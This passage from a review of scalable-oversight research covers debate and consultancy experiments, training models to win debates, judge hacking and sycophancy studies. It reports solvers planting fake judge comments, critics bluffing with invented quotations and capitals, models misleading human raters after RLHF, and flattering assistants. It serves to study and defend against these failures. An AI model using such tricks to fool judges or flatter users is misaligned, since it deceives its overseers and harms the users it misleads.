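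Debate protected mainstream judges from much of this. They moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

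These results give supervisors who use debate little reason to screen out sceptical judges. The choice of judges may matter more in consultancy, where wrong consultants most often misled the judges with the more accurate general outlook. This evidence comes from one topic, with 34 people on each side. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges.

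A second experiment used GPT-4o as the judge, with personas that copied the human judges' age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it judged 69.8% correctly, about the same as the human judges. Knowing the judge's beliefs gave the debater with the wrong answer no visible advantage, but nobody had trained these debaters to exploit it.

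It is unclear why personas helped, because they did not bring the model's verdicts closer to those of the people it imitated. After debates, the model agreed with the matching person's verdict 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. A developer might use persona judges for their accuracy, but shouldn't assume that they respond to arguments as the people they imitate would.

### Judges who start from a false belief

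Carro and colleagues used newer models and less familiar subjects in their October 2026 paper. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each pair followed from a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than an existing market. The researchers balanced each condition so that roughly half the judges began with the false broader belief.

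Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges made 507 judgements in the study. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, although judges became more confident.

A final accuracy of 57.6% is modest when there are only two answers to choose from. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. A group that small has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the final figure alone is compatible with guessing. These judges also started below 50%. If the debate had only made them doubt themselves and guess again, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which would account for more than half of the observed gain. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing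 again would not have raised its accuracy.

Two other groups also answered the same question before and after reading a debate, as the first stage of experiments on group decisions. With these groups included, accuracy across all 324 judges rose from about 48% to 59%. The rise from close to 50% to clearly above it makes a real benefit from debate more likely, though a smaller one than the headline suggests.

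Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. After reading a debate on American policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges got 58.4% of such questions right, with a confidence interval of 49% to 67%, so this could be chance. The researchers take the result as a sign that the benefit transfers, because judges tested on the debated question itself scored almost the same. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit may not transfer at all.

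Judges' confidence helped somewhat in deciding which verdicts to trust. Across the judges who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were correct 75.0% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the total. Confidence was a much better guide in the 2024 experiment with hidden stories. Judges who were less sure before the debate improved about four points more than the others. That difference may also be due to chance, but it makes sense to look for judges who don't already think they know the answer.

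### Models with planted beliefs

The same paper reports more than 75,000 decisions by model judges. Most of the models could already answer correctly on their own, so the researchers also prompted each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No planted belief | Planted beliefs, half true and half false |
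|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved without a planted belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with one. The small open models did worse. Without a planted belief, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debate, which is no better than guessing.

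Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in Claude Sonnet 4's overall figure with planted beliefs. Judges with the true belief went from 91% to 93% correct after a debate, while those with the false belief went from 13% to 8%. Both groups seem to have found support in the debate for what they already believed. Consultancy had the reverse effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% among those with the false one.

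Carro and colleagues think debate helps less when the judge has to give up a belief than when it only lacks information, as with the hidden stories. However, the planted beliefs imitate real ones imperfectly. The prompt told the judge to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that didn't change its mind may just have been following the first instruction.

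In choosing a model judge, the differences between models matter more than any general rule about AI judges. A model's accuracy before a debate is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Without planted beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were equally accurate before the debate but differed by 11 points after it.

### What judges believe about the AI

Judges also have opinions about the system they are judging. A rater who knows that a model is usually right has good reason to trust it, which can make its errors harder to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants read a long answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and could then check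 it online. Half also received research guidance from GPT-4.

The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. Time and a search engine are therefore not enough to make raters independent of the model.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who chatted with a model before answering were right 69% of the time, less often than the model alone (75%). Those who first read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's score. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, which are the cases where supervision matters.

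Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, conversations that led to right answers averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that led to wrong ones. The researchers suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Harder questions may also have taken longer to discuss, but the suspected strategy would be enough for people with a model to beat both. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those questions and on the rest. By deferring on the rest, the person scores 76% without ever catching the model in an error on a question they couldn't already answer. This strategy no longer improves on the model's score once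 the model knows everything the person knows.

A person's good score when working with a model is therefore weak evidence that they can supervise it. A developer would learn more by testing candidate supervisors on subjects they don't know, using wrong answers that the model defends well.

People may also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, always arguing against the participant's initial view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

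Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed in its code or that it couldn't hold an opinion, so they saw little point in arguing with it. In the contest between AI and expert human persuaders, nobody told listeners which they were talking to. By Tomaino's account, the AI might have done even better if they had known.

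Raters normally know they are assessing an AI. Debate could reduce the harm, because the opponent raises objections that the judge might not bother to make. But Tomaino's participants defended their own opinions against a single persuader, and debate judges may behave differently. A simple precaution would be to have judges write down their own objection to each side before they vote.

### Whether a jury does better

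AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether it would help to pool several raters' judgements, give more weight to confident raters, or let raters talk before they decide. A majority vote among independent judges amplifies their tendency to be right or wrong. If each of three judges is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, so judges who are each right 60% of the time reach 65% together, while judges who are each right 40% of the time fall to 35%.

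Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' answers into group votes. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any human procedure in the paper. The percentages correspond to 72 groups, so weighting raised the final number of correct groups by only two. Individual judges were right about 47% of the time before debate and 61% after. If three such judges voted independently, their majority would be right about 46% of the time before debate and 66% after. Most of the improvement therefore came from debate raising the average judge's accuracy above 50%, and voting then enlarged it.

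Discussion didn't measurably help. Groups of two to four people who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing for each statement, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Discussion sometimes made panels of AI judges less accurate. Each panel had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with planted beliefs that gave either the true or the false view a one-judge majority. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority abandoned the correct view during discussion.

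Even when judges did not have to reach a consensus, those in the minority were more likely than the rest to change their answers, and correct minorities did so more often than incorrect ones. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that the models may have committed more firmly to the false belief than to the true one. The judges were also discussing a finished debate with their peers and received no reward for winning.

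Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, 11.1% of correct minorities gave way, compared with 27.8% of incorrect ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve any type of panel, so varying the judges seems more useful than adding more of them. For uniform panels, it seems safer to collect votes separately than to ask the judges to agree.

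Carro and colleagues did not test voting by panels of different models, the arrangement that the case for juries most clearly supports. Their debaters also argued for assigned statements and could not look for an error that most of the jury shared.

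## What happens when models are trained to win debates

When a model is trained to win debates, an algorithm adjusts it after each batch of debates so that responses like the winning ones become more likely. A model that is only prompted to debate doesn't learn from the judge's verdicts. It may come up with an argument that fools the judge, but it is no more likely to use that argument in the next debate.

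Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that always fools the judge. Someone who picks the best of ten responses will see the trick only about 1% of the time. A training run that generates 100,000 responses will produce it about 100 times even at the starting rate, and each success makes it more common. The algorithm uses only the reward, so it reinforces the trick just as it would a sound argument.

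Tricks may also generalize to new questions more easily than real skill does. In their August 2026 experiments on debate training, Kenton and colleagues found that models rewarded by a judge earned almost as much reward on new mathematics problems as on the ones they had trained on. The drop was much larger for models rewarded for correct answers. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. Best-of-N experiments can't show this generalization because they select responses separately for each question, a limitation Arcadia Alignment acknowledges in its own work.

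### The first gains from training

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude to debate, but judges did not become significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain. The study used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the same kind of questions as Khan and colleagues, about a story hidden from the judge. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Training then favoured the version that left the judge, an adapted GPT-4-Turbo, more confident in the model's side.

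The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage of training. Judges were four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained model debated than when two copies of the earlier model did. Training never used the correct answers.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, who argued without an opponent. Training raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with them from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. GPT-4o's ranking of the debaters almost matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to please the original judge.

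Another test separated the effect of training against an opponent from the benefit of hearing both sides. Each model wrote one speech without seeing the opposing one, and the judge read the two together. Debaters and consultants did the same task, so only their training differed. From halfway through training, judges were more accurate when reading the debaters' speeches, although the difference was not significant for the final versions of the models.

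Rebuttals seem to have contributed little to accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after full debates and 75% of the time after reading two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The experiment's conditions also favored debate, because the story was hidden from the judges.

### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a task in which the judge could see the whole question. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and left the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

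A single model played both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The solver reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private, and wrote a short critique. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

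Suppose the solver's answer is wrong and the critic tries four different critiques. After each of the first three, six of the eight votes favour the solver, so the critic receives 0.25. After the fourth, only one vote favours the solver, so the critic receives 0.875 and the solver 0.125. Training makes critiques like the fourth more common. A supervisor would want this if the fourth critique had found a real mistake, but the same votes would have produced the same rewards if the solution had been correct and the critique a bluff.

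After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first response. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. They also expect debate to make models safer by catching cheating during training. For example, a coding model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

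Rewards affected behaviour more than prompts did. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and told others to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both prompts had led to the same behaviour. Training also overrode the prompt, with a better outcome, when the researchers told solvers to give wrong answers. The solvers followed this instruction at first, and one revealed it by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, they reached about the same peak accuracy as solvers with ordinary instructions.

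### How to tell that a judge is failing

Like Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues needed a measure that doesn't flatter a judge who accepts everything. They chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts (TP) and rejects (FN), and of wrong solutions it accepts (FP) and rejects (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

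An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are no better than guesses, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and 30 are wrong, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and rejects 20 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.63. The solver then learns to make wrong solutions look right, so the judge accepts 68 of the correct ones but rejects only 5 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93, while the judge's MCC falls to 0.25.

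The researchers treated a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions.

### What the critic changed

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on correct answers. The gain is only about two percentage points, and it comes from comparing three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but say this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

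The researchers consider the stability of the results more important than the peak. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its highest point. A developer with an answer key could stop training when accuracy peaks, but developers rely on judges when they have no answer key, so they can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

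Solvers without a critic learned blatant tricks. They inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. These solvers also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but they did not develop the same set of tricks.

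Training the critic alongside the solver seems to matter. In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn during training were no better than no critic. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic helped and that selecting stronger critiques had no detectable further benefit. But its experiments chose the best of at most 20 solutions, which applies much weaker optimization pressure than a full training run. A fixed critic may be good enough under that pressure but fail once the solver has had time to learn what it misses.

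Training is also a reason to reconsider rebuttals, which made no measurable difference when Elasky and colleagues tested prompted models. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the solver answer the critic when they used their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, a rebuttal kept the verdicts more accurate and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

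The arguments that produced this improvement were weak. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The better results are encouraging, but they don't show that the debate worked by bringing out good arguments.

The researchers also tried training the critic with the answer key. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. The task may also add to the difficulty, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. Even if the critic points out a real flaw in the reasoning, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to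 find out.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Saying more also helps AI persuade people, as the experiments on political opinions showed.

A critic that always wins is a problem because the solver learns from differences in its rewards. If the critic defeats 99% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones, the solver gains nothing by being correct. The critic also has a natural advantage because it can read the solution and choose the best attack, while the solver has to prepare for every objection in advance.

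Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty that grew with the number of extra words. The critic could still reason in private for as long as it liked to find errors, but it had less space to explain them. But a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, and the judge may miss it if the explanation is too compressed.

The limit also didn't stop critics from trying to hack the judge. They used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Critics with 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

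Such restrictions may be hard to choose for tasks without an answer key. In mathematics, the researchers knew which solutions were correct, so they could see that the critic was winning too often. On a task such as assessing research proposals, a critic that nearly always wins might be fooling the judge, or the proposals might be bad. A developer could set the restrictions using mathematics problems, but nobody has shown that they would work on other tasks.

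### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a similar one that Wells and others ran at about the same time. Wells and others trained a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters as both solver and critic, using competition mathematics and a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first and then condemn the solution in its last statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

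A solver can improve under a judge that is getting worse, but only while the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It makes many mistakes, but a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training pushes the solver towards correct answers. A critic that continues to improve might remove that advantage.

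Kenton and colleagues think the problems in the other experiment were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and tell good solutions from bad, and they believe the experimenters restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This could explain the spurious objections, since a critic given mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find and can win more often only by bluffing. They also point out that they used more capable models and trained all of their parameters.

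But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because their own critic also overwhelmed the judge on hard problems when it had no word limit. The word limit is probably at least as important. In both experiments, the critic had the last word and no reward for honesty, so neither factor alone can explain the difference. The comparison is also uncertain because the published Qwen curves come from a single run of each version. Testing easy and hard problems, each with and without a word limit, would help separate the effects of difficulty and the word limit.

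### Whether a better judge solves the problem

If judges fail because they are weaker than the models they assess, developers could use stronger judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether hacking depends more on the gap in strength between judge and model or on the quality of the judge itself. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained to solve school mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as the reward. The experiment used 12 pairings of model and judge, without a critic. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they assessed.

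The judges approved more answers after training in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded approvals. But the models' accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's rewards had limited that model's improvement. The smaller model made no detectable gain with either kind of reward.

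The table shows how often some of the judges accepted wrong answers from the smaller model. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
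| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones before training were generally fooled less in the end. The rank correlation between this ability and how much they were eventually fooled was −0.69. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families, as the three largest judges in the table show.

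The evidence on how quickly judges are fooled is weaker. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model. If this lead determined the speed, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long, but it was fooled 3.5 times sooner in training. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters more, although Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with only 12 pairings.

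The models learned to exploit even those judges that were about 16 times their size. The successful wrong answers usually looked like ordinary solutions. In one, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the 7B judge accepted a total of 31 instead of 41. The judges had to answer yes or no without working through the problem, which probably made them easier to fool than the standard judge in the DeepMind experiment. Even so, the results fit a hypothesis from Kenton and colleagues that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else constrains the training. A better judge may delay the problem or make it smaller, but a developer would still need an opponent or some other safeguard.

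### Persuasion when nobody objects

A model trained to win debates might also become more persuasive in ordinary conversations, where it has no opponent. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this. A test would compare how persuasive the same model is before and after debate training when it argues alone, for both right and wrong answers. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and consultants (models that argue alone) separately, but they don't report testing the debaters as consultants.

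Some related evidence suggests that persuasive skill carries over easily between listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model with only three billion parameters, trained directly to persuade other models, became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its improvement carried over to different kinds of listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar result for longer conversations with simulated listeners. But the models in both papers trained without an opponent, so the results don't show whether skills learned in debate would transfer.

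Human debaters offer a loose comparison. The debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience and did better than crowd workers. But they were also highly selected and well prepared, so their debate training may not explain the difference.

Whether debate training makes an AI model more manipulative may depend on which role the model has learned. A solver trained against a critic is rewarded for clear solutions that stand up to checking, and in the DeepMind experiment it avoided many of the tricks that solvers learned without a critic. Debate might therefore make a model less manipulative than training on a judge's approval alone would. The critic's role is more worrying because it gives the model practice at bluffing. The solver and critic are the same model, so discarding the critic's responses after training doesn't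 remove what the model learned by writing them, and a different prompt might bring out the bluffing after deployment.

Using separate models for the two roles would avoid this, but Kenton and colleagues note that it would double the memory needed for parameters. The critic's skills might also be of limited use against people, who may be less swayed by capital letters than Flash Lite is. And a critic restricted to 150 words gets no practice at writing the long, fact-filled messages that have worked best on people.

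## How sycophancy changes persuasion and judging

A model can also win approval through sycophancy, by shifting its answer towards what the listener already thinks instead of changing the listener's mind. Experimenters therefore measure sycophancy by varying what a person claims to believe and checking whether the model's answer changes. In persuasion experiments, they vary what the model argues and check whether the person's view changes.

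Suppose an answer claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A rater who already believes this will probably approve the answer. A rater with no opinion may also approve it if it includes a convincing explanation. Either way, a wrong answer earns the reward. The undecided rater needs someone to point out the flaw in the explanation, but the one who already believed the claim needs someone to change their mind. Correcting for sycophancy can therefore take more persuasion.

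### From ratings to flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of how ratings might produce sycophancy. They began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. They also backed down when a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

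The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer the rater had preferred. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of approval. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The ratings therefore mildly rewarded agreement, and training could amplify this effect.

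Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 misconceptions, each with a reply that agreed with the user and a reply that corrected them. When the correction gave no reasons, the model rated the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

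The 95% figure exaggerates the preference for agreement, because the researchers chose each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts and compared it with a bare contradiction. Crowd workers who compared the agreeing replies with explained corrections also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the replies were not flattering them. A reply that flatters one person may have to persuade another, so a model that gets better at defending its users' mistakes is learning both to flatter and to persuade.

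The evidence for the last link, from preference model to behaviour, is less consistent. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and copied users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only source.

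In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, taken at different stages of training. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which had only learned to predict text, but present in every version that had gone through further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later stages include imitation of example conversations as well as training on preferences, so cleaning up the preference ratings might not remove the habit.

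### When wrong answers become more convincing

In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the model could usually see what the user believed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what a model learns from human approval when it can't see this. They trained small models on two tasks, questions about long stories and programming problems, and had people evaluate the models' answers to 250 questions per task before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts.

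The researchers used three sources of reward. The first was a model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about these stories. The second was a model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose the better of two answers. The third, used for programming, rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

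| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so the comparison is fair. On the story questions, the trained models invented statistics and quotations that people found believable, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full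 set, but it failed the student's first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, which suggests they had not become careless.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found problems in the code that change what the experiment means. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR conference's blog, that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models weren't given the stories at any point. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

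Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't test the other story setting or repeat the human evaluations. In programming, the cuts were milder and affected roughly a third of the problems. The researchers would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of the programming result.

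Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique. They pointed out that many companies also cut long inputs to save computing power. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long document. Their reply justifies withholding the story from the reward model better than it justifies shortening the stories, because scalable oversight concerns models with more knowledge than their judges. Here the trained model usually had too little information to answer.

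The people in the experiment did approve more wrong answers, so a model can learn to mislead evaluators even when nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception. It is still unclear how often this happens when the model has a fair chance of being right, and the one rerun suggests that it may then learn to answer correctly instead. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and note that systems in public use have already learned to mislead people, though from users' feedback rather than the verdicts of paid raters.

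### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't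 publish a comparison that isolates the thumbs-up reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed.

The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them because the numbers were positive. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured the same approval the model had learned to win. A developer who trains a model on one group's approval needs a test that doesn't depend on that approval.

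OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. The company said the sycophancy became clear after two days of real use.

### What agreeable models do to their users

Later experiments measured how agreeable models affect the people who talk to them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged against the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

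They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one adjusted not to be. After eight turns, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, a 25% difference. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined someone else's dilemma and read a single reply.

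In those two experiments, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the community against the user. Some of the difference may therefore come from that reply persuading people they were wrong, rather than from the flattery persuading them they were right. A third group that received no advice would separate the two effects.

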